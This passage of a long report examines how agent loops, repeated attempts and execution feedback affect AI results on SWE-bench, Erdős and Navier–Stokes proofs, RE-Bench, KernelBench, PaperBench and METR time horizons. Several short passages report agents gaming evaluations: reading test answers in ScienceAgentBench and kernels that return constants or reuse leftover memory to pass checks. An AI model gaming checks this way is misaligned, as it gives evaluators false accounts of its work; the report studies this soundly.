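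Even when some of the ten answers are correct, a selection method still has to pick one of them. Choosing at random brings the invented model back to 20%. To match the agent's 75%, the method would have to pick a correct answer on 84% of the issues where at least one of the ten is correct.

The IOI results show how hard it can be to select the best programs. If OpenAI had submitted 50 of o1-ioi's programs at random, they would have scored 156 points on average. The selection procedure raised this to 213. When OpenAI raised the limit to 10,000 submissions per problem, so that the contest's own grading could identify the best programs, the score was 362. The procedure therefore achieved only about 28% of the gain possible with perfect selection. On CodeForces, simple tests accounted for most of the gain. Discarding programs that failed the public examples raised o1-ioi's rating from 1807 to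 2092, and the full procedure raised it to 2214.

Bug reports rarely include examples as good as those in contest problems. Filtering patches with an agent's own tests would let many wrong ones through, since most of the commercial agents' failures in the study by Lin and colleagues had passed such tests at least once.

#### Ten attempts on SWE-bench

*SWE-Replay* (Ding and Zhang, 2026) tries to get more from repeated attempts by making them less alike. After one ordinary run, each new attempt either starts from scratch or returns to a step in an earlier run, with equal probability. To choose the step, the method discards runs whose patches broke existing tests and favors steps where the agent had opened an unusual set of files. Among those, it prefers steps with more paragraphs of written reasoning. It then restores the code to its state at that step, and the agent takes a different action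 and continues from there.

Both this method and the ordinary one made ten attempts per issue and picked a patch in roughly the way Agentless does. These are the results for SWE-bench Verified in mini-SWE-agent:

| Model | Ten fresh attempts | Cost per issue | Ten attempts with reuse | Cost per issue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 58.0% | $1.52 | 60.2% | $1.32 |
| Devstral Small 2 | 62.2% | $1.53 | 63.2% | $1.36 |
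| Gemini 3 Pro | 75.4% | $2.88 | 75.6% | $2.38 |

Reuse reliably cut costs, by up to 17.4%. Ding and Zhang report an improvement of up to 3.8% relative to the original score, which amounts to 2.2 percentage points. Gemini 3 Pro's improvement was a single issue out of 500. The largest gain came on SWE-bench Multilingual, where Devstral Small 2 rose from 31.0% to 38.0%.

These figures compare two ways of making ten attempts, so they don't reveal what ten attempts add to one. A rough answer is available for Gemini 3 Pro, which resolved 74.2% in the public single-attempt run that Chen, Peng and colleagues used as a baseline. The settings may differ, but a gain of about one point is very little for ten runs' worth of work. The bottleneck could be the selection, or the remaining issues could be ones that Gemini 3 Pro almost never resolves. (Dividing a fixed time budget into several attempts works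 better on some RE-Bench tasks, where a score identifies the best one.)

For SWE-bench, then, extra computation alone does not seem to explain the agents' lead well. Repeated attempts help weaker models considerably when there is a good way to choose among the results, but strong agents gain little from more turns or runs. Generating more single answers does not give the model the information it lacks.

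### Two proofs from 2026

That obstacle is much smaller in mathematics. The statement of a problem usually contains everything needed to solve it, apart from known theorems that a model may already have learned, and a reader or a program can check a finished proof. Mathematics is therefore where long reasoning should have the best chance of replacing an agentic loop. Two of the year's most famous results came from very different ways of using computation.

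#### One long run on unit distances

In 1946, Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The best known arrangements, based on a square grid, gave only slightly more than n pairs. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better, giving at most n^(1+o(1)) pairs, where o(1) shrinks to zero as n grows. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had disproved the conjecture. The proof constructs arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) pairs, for a fixed δ above zero, using number systems from algebraic number theory instead of the grid.

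OpenAI describes the model as a general-purpose reasoner, with no scaffold for searching through proof strategies. OpenAI gave it the problem as part of a test on a collection of Erdős problems. Alon, Bloom and colleagues, outside mathematicians who checked the proof, give a matching account of its origin in *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*. They write that the model generated the mathematics "in one shot" and that people then improved the exposition with the help of Codex.

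In the OpenAI Podcast's *How a reasoning model cracked an 80-year-old math problem*, the researchers say the model could browse the web and run Python, much as Codex can. They recall it looking up "unit" in the Cambridge dictionary, but they don't think it wrote any code. So it technically worked in an agent loop, but the mathematics came from one long stretch of reasoning, with no sign that execution feedback or other agents contributed.

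OpenAI afterwards measured how often its models solved the problem with different amounts of reasoning, and the success rate rose to almost 50% at the longest settings. At that rate, four independent attempts would include at least one correct proof about 94% of the time. *On LLM Math Capabilities* (Rybin, 2026) compared OpenAI's curve with the formula for repeated attempts and found that the same amount of computation was more likely to produce a correct proof in one longer run than in several shorter ones. A plausible reason is that a long run can build on its earlier work, while each new attempt starts from nothing. These results come from a single problem, though, which OpenAI chose to study because its models had solved it.

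Rybin also estimates that the run used between one and two million tokens and cost at most $100. This assumes that the original reasoning was 20 times as long as the roughly 120 pages of summaries OpenAI published, and the factor of 20 is a guess. The proof may have needed not much more than the million or so tokens that Claude Opus 5 used per SWE-bench issue in Vals AI's runs, although much of an agent's token count is repeated text.

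More attempts would not necessarily solve other open problems. Rybin puts GPT-5.5 Pro's success rate on minor open problems at 0.4% per attempt. If every problem had that chance, a thousand attempts at each would solve 98% of them. But Rybin suspects that the model can solve about 0.4% of the problems and not the others, in which case the extra attempts would solve almost no additional problems.

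#### Ten thousand agents on Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and one of the Millennium Prize Problems asks whether their solutions can break down. In September 2026, OpenAI published a proof that they can, with the fluid's speed becoming infinite in a finite time under a smooth outside force. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that 10,000 autonomous agents, directed by OpenAI's mathematicians, found the proof.

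MENA Startup Digest's *OpenAI Says AI System Solved Navier-Stokes Problem After 88 Hours*, an account of OpenAI's announcement, reports that the agents explored different approaches, exchanged intermediate findings and used Codex to combine promising ideas. They sent 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens, an average of 13 million per agent. The total is at least 65,000 times Rybin's estimate for the unit-distance proof.

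Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) puts the cost at "millions of dollars". Simon Willison calculates that 300 billion output tokens would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. At the same price, the 130 billion tokens would cost $6.5 million, but OpenAI used a stronger internal model whose running costs are unknown.

The agents could also reliably tell when they had succeeded. TechSpot reports that they produced a formal proof in Lean, a language in which a program checks every step. Such a checker can pick out one correct proof among thousands of failures, which largely removes the selection problem that limits repeated attempts on SWE-bench.

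Outside information may have mattered more than it first appears. Axios reports that OpenAI began the effort after its researchers heard rumors that two Millennium Prize Problems had been solved. Such rumors make a problem look solvable, which is a good reason to spend millions of dollars on it. The rumors were about the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen their unpublished work, but credit for the result is still disputed.

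The agents may not have needed to share their findings. They may have succeeded mainly because the model was stronger, or because 10,000 searches are more likely to find a proof than one. Testing this would take another run with the same model and the same number of tokens, but no communication between agents.

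## Research tasks that need experiments

Losing the ability to run code barely affected bug fixing, but Lin and colleagues expected it to matter more for tasks such as making a program faster. Much machine-learning research is work of this kind. A researcher who wants a training run to finish sooner or a model to make fewer errors usually has to try a change and measure the result to know whether it helps.

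### Seven tasks with a score to improve

In *RE-Bench*, Wijk, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested people and AI agents on seven such tasks, which they call environments. Each provides a working but weak starting solution, a machine with one to six H100 GPUs (the processors that do most AI computing) and a way to score progress. The tasks are to speed up a fine-tuning script, write a fast program for a GPU, repair a language model with damaged embeddings, use small training runs to predict good settings for a large one, build a language model without some of the usual operations, fine-tune GPT-2 to answer questions, and write a scaffold that solves programming-contest problems in Rust.

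The raw scores come in different units, such as seconds and error rates, so Wijk and colleagues put them on a common scale. The starting solution scores 0 and a strong reference solution scores 1. In its simplest form, the conversion is

(raw score − starting score) / (reference score − starting score)

Suppose a script takes 100 seconds at the start and 60 in the reference solution. An agent that gets it down to 75 seconds scores (75 − 100)/(60 − 100), or about 0.63, and one that gets it down to 50 scores 1.25. Unlike on SWE-bench, where a partial fix earns no credit, every second saved raises the score, even after the agent has beaten the reference.

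The fine-tuning script is a good example of what an agent learns from experiments. The agent has to make the script faster without changing what it does. Suppose it first runs the script with a profiler, a tool that records where the time goes, and finds that the GPU sits idle for 30 of the 100 seconds while the script loads data. Rewriting the arithmetic would therefore be a poor place to start. The agent changes the loading code so that the next batch loads during the current calculation, and times the script again. It now takes 80 seconds, a saving of 20 seconds rather than the possible 30, so something else must still be holding up the GPU. The agent then tries less precise arithmetic, which brings the time down to 60 seconds, but a comparison shows that the fine-tuned model has changed too much, so it has to undo the edit. A model that only read the script might have thought of all these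 changes, but it would have had to guess how much time each would save and which one would change the fine-tuned model too much.

For comparison, 61 human experts made 71 eight-hour attempts. They scored above zero in 82% of the attempts and matched or beat the reference solution in 24%.

### More hours and more tries

The 2024 agents used OpenAI's o1-preview and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With a total budget of two hours per environment, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts scored slightly higher than the best agents, and with 32 hours, they scored twice as high as the best agent.

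For the experts, 32 hours means four eight-hour attempts by different people, with only the best one counting. Agents can split the same time into shorter runs. Wijk and colleagues plot agents' scores for repeated runs of 30 minutes and of two hours, and 32 hours is enough for 64 of the shorter runs or 16 of the longer ones. Keeping only the best of several runs, known as best-of-k, works well when the environment's own score can identify the best run.

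Short runs suit agents that rarely make progress but occasionally find a very good solution, which fairly describes the agents of 2024. Most of their solutions scored close to zero, but they submitted new ones more than ten times as fast as the experts, and a few were excellent. On the GPU program, both models found solutions that beat those of all nine experts.

A hypothetical agent that succeeds in one half-hour run out of 20, and otherwise scores nothing, has a 19% chance of at least one success in two hours (four runs), 56% in eight hours and 96% in 32 hours. The extra runs help a great deal, but none of them builds on the others. Someone who learns from each experiment gains more from a long run, because they can start the sixth hour from what they found in the fifth, which is probably why the experts pulled ahead. The two-hour comparison may also be a little unfair to the experts, since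 they were planning for eight hours and may have spent the first two reading and setting up.

The choice of scaffold also affects how an agent spends its time. Wijk and colleagues used two scaffolds. Modular is an ordinary agent loop, while AIDE keeps a tree of complete programs and has the model write a new one, debug a broken one or improve a working one. AIDE therefore handles some of the planning that Modular leaves to the model, and makes it easier to return to an earlier version when an approach fails.

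### Scores in 2026

Later models nearly exhausted the benchmark. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* page gives results from run logs that METR published, with each run counted as a pass or a fail:

| Model | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| o1-preview | 1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new) | 9% |
| o3 | 19% |
| GPT-5.2 | 35% |
| GPT-5 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% |

These pass rates aren't directly comparable with the 2024 scores. In 2024, all the agents, including those using o1-preview, outscored the experts at two hours, but o1-preview passes only about 1% of runs here. A pass evidently requires much more than beating people who have just started, and a single run doesn't have the advantage of best-of-k. GPT-5.3-Codex passed 25% of the time, less than the older GPT-5, so the set-up or chance must account for some of the differences between models. But the rise from 1% to 97%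 is far too large for either to explain.

METR (2026) has since evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 on five other tasks, including a restricted version of the NanoGPT Speedrun, a competition to train a small language model as quickly as possible. In METR's pilot study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people were randomly assigned either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5 and had eight hours of active work to speed up a fine-tuning script. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the others reached in eight. Both groups could run as many experiments as the time allowed, so the 1.8-fold gain comes from the better model and does not measure the value of experimenting.

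RE-Bench also lacks a single-answer condition, in which a model submits its first program without running it. Its scores measure how much agents gain from more time and more attempts, but they can't be used to calculate how much performance drops without the agentic loop. A benchmark of much smaller tasks comes closer to measuring that drop.

### What each kind of feedback adds

*KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tests how well models write GPU kernels, the small programs that carry out a neural network's arithmetic on a GPU. In each of the 250 tasks, the model is given code in PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library, and has to write a faster replacement. A hundred tasks involve a single operation such as a matrix multiplication, another hundred a short sequence of operations, and 50 a whole network. A program checks the new code against the original on five random inputs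 and then times both. The scores below are the share of tasks where the model's kernel was both correct and faster than PyTorch.

Ouyang and colleagues compared one kernel per task with ten. In one set-up, the model wrote ten kernels independently. In the others, it wrote ten in sequence, each a revision of the last. It saw either its previous version alone, that version with compiler errors and correctness results, or all of these with profiler timings. A task counted as solved if any of the ten kernels qualified. The program controlled what was run and what the model saw, so this was a fixed pipeline with execution feedback, and the model could not design its own experiments.

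The open reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 gained most:

| What DeepSeek-R1 could do | Single operations | Sequences | Whole networks | Tasks solved, of 250 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write one kernel | 12% | 36% | 2% | 49 |
| Revise, seeing its last version | 18% | 44% | 4% | 64 |
| Revise, also seeing errors and test results | 41% | 62% | 12% | 109 |
| Revise, also seeing timings | 43% | 72% | 18% | 124 |

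DeepSeek-R1 solved 75 fewer tasks with one kernel and no feedback than with the full setup, a loss of 30 points, or 60% of the higher score. Because that compares one try with ten, the second row, which also had ten tries, is a fairer baseline. DeepSeek-R1 solved 60 more tasks in the last row than in the second, a gain of 24 points with the same number of calls to the model. Lin and colleagues found a gap of 1.25 points when they banned execution in bug fixing. The two experiments use different models, and the bug-fixing agents could look around the repository, so the ratio between the two gaps means little. The difference in size is still hard to attribute to chance.

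Errors and test results account for 45 of the 60 tasks, and timings for the other 15. So even on a speed benchmark, DeepSeek-R1 needed feedback mainly to get its code working. It wrote a correct kernel within ten rounds for more than 90% of the single operations and sequences. When it still failed, the code nearly always ran but gave wrong answers. Ouyang and colleagues suggest this is because a compiler error is more specific than a failed correctness check, which doesn't point to the faulty line.

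Weaker models benefited much less from the same information. DeepSeek-V3, which does not reason at length before answering, solved 14 tasks with one kernel, 32 with ten independent kernels, and 32 with ten rounds of revision using full feedback. Revision with feedback did better than independent tries on single operations (19% versus 11%) but worse on sequences (6% versus 14%). So the whole benefit of the loop for DeepSeek-V3 could have come from having ten chances. Ouyang and colleagues could not run the same check on DeepSeek-R1 because its interface had no setting for randomness.

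More attempts did not help on some tasks. With 100 independent attempts, DeepSeek-V3's score on sequences rose from 4% to 37%, but it never produced a correct kernel for one group of 34 convolutions. All the attempts shared these failures, so generating more answers to the same prompt can't fix them.

### A larger search for faster kernels

The original KernelBench experiments spent less than a dollar per problem. METR's *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (2025) tested how much further the same models could go with a bigger budget and a better scaffold. Its scaffold, KernelAgent, begins with eight attempts at once. Whenever an attempt finishes, KernelAgent picks a starting point from the original code and the attempts so far, taking their speed into account, and has the model write a new version. It makes up to 300 attempts per problem, or 40 with o1, which cost eight times as much.

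METR published one of the resulting kernels, which o1 wrote for an operation that finds the position of the smallest number in each column of a table. A GPU divides such work into blocks that run side by side. Comments in the code compare the kernel with a design that gives each column its own block, which would take 4,096 blocks here. In the new version each block handles eight columns, so there are 512 blocks and the GPU spends less time starting them. The kernel runs 2.19 times as fast as the PyTorch code. Giving each block more columns can also leave parts of the GPU idle, so it is hard to say in advance whether the best number per block is four, eight or 32.

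In the original KernelBench runs, the best result for each problem from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 gave an average speedup of 1.05 times. With KernelAgent, the same three models reached 1.81 times, which raised the typical saving in running time from about 5% to about 45%. OpenAI's o3-mini reached 1.81 times by itself, and taking the best result from all the models gave 2.01 times.

This is a much bigger effect than any change of scaffold on SWE-bench, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the loop. KernelAgent had many more attempts, better prompts and documentation for the programming languages, and it spent up to $35, compared with about $1 for the original runs. METR also changed the tasks, removing 45 of the 250 because of flaws and adding 14 harder ones from recent AI systems such as DeepSeek-V3. The comparison can't separate the benefit of building on earlier kernels from the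 benefit of trying 300 times.

It does show that returns can diminish slowly when there is a reliable measurement. The speedups were still growing after 200 to 300 attempts. On SWE-bench Verified, by contrast, Gemini 3 Pro seems to have scored about one point higher with ten attempts than with one.

METR also fine-tuned GPT-4o on 1,200 of the best kernels from the search, which closed almost all of the gap between it and o3-mini on the 14 new problems. If that result holds on a larger set of problems, fine-tuning on some of what a model learns by experiment could improve its later first answers. But the agents could not adapt FlashAttention 2, a well-known kernel written by human experts, to new constraints, and METR doubted that a similar agent could ever write something as sophisticated.

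### Why a measured goal depends on feedback

A bug report describes what the program should do. For a bug like the one in `kernS`, running the code mostly confirms a conclusion the model could have reached by reasoning. A request to make a program as fast as possible doesn't describe the answer, and the result depends on facts that are not in the code.

The hardware is one of those facts. On sequences of operations, DeepSeek-R1's first kernels beat PyTorch in 36% of cases on one Nvidia GPU, the L40S, and in 47% on another, the A10G. Someone who knew both chips very well might have predicted some of this difference, but an agent can measure it in seconds by running the code. Predicting how a neural network will respond to a new training method is harder still, and the test may take hours.

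Bug fixing also ends once the program behaves correctly, so an agent that gets it right the first time can't do better by testing. When the goal is speed, however, an agent can usually improve on a program it has already made faster. PerfAgent's speedups, for example, kept growing over several versions.

A score also lets an agent discard its mistakes. If version seven of a kernel is slower than version six, the agent keeps version six and has wasted only one attempt. Bug-fixing agents don't have this protection when they rely on their own tests. A score helps independent attempts just as much, which is why best-of-k did so well on RE-Bench and for DeepSeek-V3.

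The same reasoning applies outside computing. *Autonomous Science Bench* (2026) gives agents six research problems in biology, chemistry and materials science, each of which would take an expert 8 to 12 hours. The agent chooses which experiments to run, and a simulated laboratory returns the measurements, usually by replaying published data. For the problem on nucleases, enzymes that cut DNA or RNA, the agent can test four batches of 96 designs. These 384 designs are 1.9% of a pool of about 20,000, so a random selection would have a 1.9% chance of including the best one. If the first 96 results show which features a good design has, the agent can use the other 288 tests on designs with those features. Comparing this with a run in which the agent must choose all 384 at once would measure how much it gains from seeing results along the way, with the same number of experiments.

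All of this depends on having a useful score, which many research decisions lack. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models remain weaker at tasks that need judgment than at coding.

### Error messages without an agent

Some scientific programming falls between fixing a described bug and searching for the best possible score. *ScienceAgentBench* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) contains 102 tasks drawn from 44 published papers in bioinformatics, computational chemistry, geography, and psychology and neuroscience. One task is to write a complete Python program that trains a model to predict whether a drug is toxic and whether US regulators approved it. The program passes if the model reaches a set level of accuracy on held-out data. In other tasks, the program has to draw a map or use motion-sensor readings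 to calculate when a person fell asleep.

The study tested five models in three set-ups: a single answer, self-debugging, and the OpenHands agent loop. In self-debugging, a program runs the model's code and sends back any errors for the model to correct. This is a short fixed pipeline, so comparing it with OpenHands tests whether the model gains from choosing what to do when it can see errors either way.

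Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 32.4% of the tasks with self-debugging, the best result of any of the five models, but 21.6% with the OpenHands agent framework, a difference of 11 tasks. Self-debugging also cost one-seventeenth as much. This is partly because the tasks left little to explore. Each prompt for a set-up without file tools included a description and preview of the data, and the answer was one self-contained program. Early results on SWE-bench suggest that the models of 2024 also used agent tools poorly, and a newer model might well do better with OpenHands than with self-debugging.

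The reasoning model o1-preview solved up to 42.2% of the tasks, at more than ten times the cost of the other models. More reasoning seems to help on these tasks too, although o1-preview also differs from the other models in other ways.

Error messages are limited feedback, because a program can run without crashing and still train a poor model. An agent with access to the data can measure the model's accuracy itself by holding back some of the training examples. But access to the data also lets agents cheat. In early trials, some read the correct answers for the test data and reported them without training anything. Chen and colleagues then replaced those answers with dummy values in every task that involved building a model.

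### Agents that stop too soon

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) sets much longer tasks. An agent gets one of 20 machine-learning papers from a 2024 conference and has to reproduce its results from scratch, without looking at the original code. Human experts would need at least several days for each paper. The agent submits its code, and the researchers run it on a fresh machine so that results the agent merely typed in don't count.

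PaperBench grades agents against lists of requirements, each written with help from one of the paper's authors. The lists contain 8,316 requirements in total. Some cover whether the code for an experiment looks correct, some whether it ran, and some whether the results agree with the paper. A language model checks each requirement, and the final score is a weighted average. Unlike an agent in RE-Bench, an agent in PaperBench can't see its score as it works. It can run experiments and compare the results with the paper, but it has to decide for itself whether the job is done.

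The best agent, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21.0%. On three of the papers, people with doctoral-level training in machine learning scored 41.4% after 48 hours, taking the best of three attempts, while o1 scored 26.6%.

Starace and colleagues compared a basic agent, which could stop whenever it chose, with a version called IterativeAgent that had to keep working and received instructions to take one small step at a time. On the requirements about writing the code, the change had these effects:

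| Model | Basic agent | Made to keep working | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 19.5% | 43.3% | +23.8 |
| o3-mini | 5.1% | 16.4% | +11.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 35.4% | 27.5% | −7.9 |

Both versions are agent loops, so these figures don't measure how much performance would drop without a loop. They do show that a loop doesn't help a model that leaves it early. In the basic agent, o1 could have written more of the code but stopped less than halfway to what it could do. An evaluation that used only the basic agent would have seriously underestimated o1 and ranked it well below Claude, although o1 ranks higher in the other version.

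Claude's drop is one of the clearer cases in which pushing a model to iterate lowered its score. Claude may have been less likely to stop early, in which case the new rule would have helped it little, while poorly suited instructions could still have lowered its score. Because the instructions and the rule changed together, the comparison doesn't show which one caused the drop.

Even the agents that kept going ran rather small experiments. Starace and colleagues allowed each submission up to 12 hours to reproduce its results, but the average submission finished in five and a half minutes. Scores also suggest that agents are better at writing experiments than completing them. On a cheaper version of the benchmark that grades only the code, o1 scored 43.4%. A line that Starace and colleagues fitted to o1's scores on the two versions predicts a score of about 25% on the full benchmark (0.45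 × 43.4 + 5). The correlation is weak (0.48), so an agent can write good code for a paper and still score poorly once the code is run.

Extra time did not help these agents much either. *What Makes AI Research Replicable?* (2025) reports that neither agent improved much after the first hour in the PaperBench results, so its own experiments with them stop at one hour. On RE-Bench, too, people made better use of extra hours than the agents of that period did.

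### When more iteration makes things worse

If a benchmark keeps the best of several versions, a later version can't lower the score. In KernelBench, for instance, a model that writes a fast kernel in round two has solved the task even if it ruins the code in round three. Iteration can lower the score only when the grader uses the final version, or when extra information leads the model to a worse approach from the beginning.

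In KernelBench, more feedback sometimes lowered a model's score. The open model Llama 3.1 70B solved 9% of the single operations when it saw only its previous kernel and 5% when it also saw errors and test results. DeepSeek-V3 solved 22% of the whole networks with errors and test results, and 14% when it also saw timings. That is a fall from 11 to seven of the 50 networks, which could be luck. But o1's score in single answers also fell when it was given examples of expert optimization techniques, because it attempted more ambitious kernels and more of them failed to run. The same may have happened when DeepSeek-V3 saw timings.

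*RSIBench-Data* (2026) recorded what happens after an agent's best result. Its agents do research on training data to improve another model's scores on benchmarks such as SWE-bench Verified. In 23 cases the agent continued after reaching its highest score. Its last candidate could not beat that score by definition, but it matched it in only five cases and was worse in the other 18. Submitting the best candidate instead of the last would have avoided these declines, and the agent would have lost only the time and money it spent continuing.

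Claude Sonnet 5 spent almost nine hours and $157 on Terminal-Bench 2.0, and the model it trained scored 5.6%. GPT-5.6 Sol spent $300 to reach 9% on SWE-bench Pro, the best result of any agent on that benchmark. Each experiment is slow and gives the agent only a single score, which isn't enough to show what was wrong with the data.

An agent can also raise its score without doing the work. Some of the tasks that METR removed from KernelBench had outputs that barely changed with the input. One type asked for the average of a softmax, a function whose outputs always add up to 1. The average therefore depends only on the number of outputs, and a kernel that returns that constant passes the check and runs very fast. METR also removed a solution that was implausibly fast. It had apparently been given memory that the reference program had just used and that still held the right answer.

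Very short tasks cause a different problem, because the time needed to start a kernel can hide any improvement in the kernel itself. *KernelBench v0.1*, the Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's revision of the benchmark, made the inputs much larger. The running time of one simple operation rose from 0.013 milliseconds to 6.97, long enough for the measurement to reflect the speed of the code. An agent that works from noisy timings can easily keep a change that did nothing or discard one that helped.

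Manifund's *kernelbench an independent benchmark for ai automated gpu kernel engineering* describes a separate project whose developer checks every run for such tricks before publishing its score, and has disqualified several impressive results. The developer also records how many tokens the model wrote for each kernel, reasoning that a 15-fold speedup means something different at 800,000 tokens than at 100,000.

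## Task length with and without a loop

About 90% of SWE-bench Verified fixes would take an experienced engineer less than an hour, and the loop seemed to matter more on longer work such as large Rust patches. Studying that pattern properly requires a measure of task length. The most widely used one comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically need for tasks that the model completes half the time.

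### How METR measures a horizon

METR's suite has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, including some from RE-Bench. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives one very slow person less influence than an ordinary average would. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that a task typically has about four human attempts. For 29% of tasks, METR had no usable timings and relied on an expert's estimate.

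The model then works on each task in an agent loop, with tools and a limit on tokens and time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes six independent runs per task, after which people review any run that seems to have cheated. The results go into a logistic curve, fitted separately for each model:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t)

Here p is the chance of success and t is the time the task takes a human. The number α reflects how strong the model is, and β reflects how quickly its success falls as tasks get longer. Because the formula uses the logarithm of t, going from one minute to two has the same effect as going from four hours to eight. The 50% time horizon is the value of t at which p is one half. The left side is then zero, so t = 2^(α/β).

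A hypothetical model with α = 3.6 and β = 0.6, with time measured in minutes, has a horizon of 2^6, or 64 minutes. Its predicted success rate is 77% on 16-minute tasks and 23% on tasks that take a little over four hours. The rate reaches 80% only on tasks of about 13 minutes or less, so a one-hour horizon doesn't mean the model is reliable on half-hour tasks.

The horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long a model can work. METR says agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they take fewer actions. They often write code in one go that a person would build up by trial and error. A four-hour task may therefore need far fewer turns than four hours of human work would suggest, and the horizon doesn't measure how many.

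### Why longer tasks should need a loop more

Suppose a task has 100 steps, and the model has a 1% chance of getting each one wrong. If a single uncorrected error ruins the result, the chance of success is 0.99^100, or about 37%. If the model works in a loop and repairs nine in ten of its errors, the chance of an uncorrected error at each step falls to 0.1%, and the chance of success rises to 0.999^100, or about 90%.

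The same arithmetic for shorter and longer tasks shows how the value of repair changes:

| Steps | No errors repaired | Nine in ten repaired | Loss in points | Loss as a share of the higher score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 99% | 9 | 9% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% | 54 | 60% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 37% | 37 | over 99.9% |

The relative loss from removing the loop keeps growing as tasks get longer, but the loss in percentage points eventually shrinks because even a model that repairs its errors usually fails on very long tasks.

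Without repairs, this model has an even chance of finishing a task of 69 steps. With nine in ten errors repaired, it has the same chance of finishing one of 693 steps. Repairing a share r of errors makes the achievable length about 1/(1 − r) times as long. Repairing half of the errors therefore doubles the length, and so does raising the repaired share from 90% to 95%. By this reasoning, small differences in feedback quality should matter a great deal on long tasks.

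A model that reasons in writing may also notice and fix errors within a single answer. If reasoning catches half the errors and the loop catches nine in ten, the loop extends the achievable task length fivefold instead of tenfold. The calculation also assumes that repairs never introduce new errors, which favors agents.

Some data look consistent with a constant error rate. If the risk of a fatal error is the same for each hour of human work, the success rate should halve each time the human time grows by a fixed amount. Holmes and Schmitt (2026), in *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler*, studied 50 recent problems from Project Euler, a website whose problems each require a mathematical idea and a program to compute a number. They sorted the problems into six groups by human time and fitted such a curve to each of 22 model set-ups. The typical fit was good, with a median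 R² of 0.92 (where 1 is perfect). GPT-5.4's predicted success rate halved with every 4.1 hours of human time.

A constant error rate also implies that a model's 80% horizon will be 32% of its 50% horizon. Holmes and Schmitt's separate logistic fits put GPT-5.4's horizons at 1.35 and 4.28 hours, a ratio of 32%, but Gemini 3.1 Pro's ratio is 51%, so the rule doesn't hold for every model. Each of the exponential fits also rests on only six points. Holmes and Schmitt point out that a Project Euler problem often depends on finding one key idea rather than completing a long chain of steps without a mistake.

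Repeated runs on METR's tasks are harder to reconcile with random slips. If most failures came from bad luck at some step, a model would succeed on some runs of a task and fail on others. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found that when a model attempted the same task several times, its runs all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases. That figure would have been only about 60% if the runs were independent and METR's type of curve gave the correct chance of success on each task.

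Many failures therefore seem to recur when the same model retries the same task, which limits what extra attempts can add. A loop that only corrects slips would not help a model with a task it doesn't know how to do, so the 1/(1 − r) formula probably overstates the benefit of repair.

Even without slips, loops help on long tasks because some problems appear only after earlier ones are fixed, which is too late for a single answer to address them. METR's typical multi-hour task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes another problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers what has already failed. METR doesn't count a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a thousand-hour task, because many people could do them at the same time. The longer the task, the more problems its fixes are likely to expose.

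### How far one reply can go

A long task doesn't always require a loop. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested models on long tasks that involve no discovery. The model gets a dictionary that assigns a number to each word. It then looks up the words it is given and adds their numbers to a running total. The model has the plan and all the facts from the start, so it can fail only by making mistakes in the steps.

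Without written reasoning, even very large models could handle only a few additions in a single reply. GPT-5, which reasons before it answers, could handle more than a thousand. With written reasoning, a model can do long tasks of this kind without the loop one might have expected them to need.

Sinha and colleagues also split the work over many rounds, each with new words. Larger models kept an accurate total for more rounds, even when smaller ones were almost perfect on a single round. Accuracy per step fell as the rounds went on, which contradicts the assumption of a constant error rate. To find out why, the researchers planted wrong totals in the record of earlier rounds. Models made more new errors when their history contained more errors. Increasing model size did not fix this, but written reasoning largely prevented it.

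This is a weakness of loops, because an agent's conversation contains its mistakes as well as its discoveries. Without feedback that exposes the original error, a longer conversation can make the agent less accurate. Gemini 2.5 Pro's failed 82-turn run on a SymPy issue looks like the same problem in real code. However, adding numbers is much simpler than programming, and a wrong total gives the model no error message to learn from.

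### From three minutes to more than 16 hours

Another 2026 study measured the length of tasks that models can do with no written reasoning, using only what they can work out internally before they start to answer. Across 43 benchmarks, it put GPT-5.5's 50% time horizon at about three minutes and found that such horizons had doubled roughly once a year.

METR's horizons for agents passed 16 hours in the same year. The loop alone doesn't account for the 320-fold gap between 16 hours and three minutes. The three-minute figure comes from models without written reasoning, and written reasoning can make a very large difference even in a single answer, as it did for Gemini 1.5 Pro on SWE-bench. The two horizons are also based on different tasks and on human times from different people. They come from different models too, since METR's list of horizons in May 2026 had no entry for GPT-5.5.

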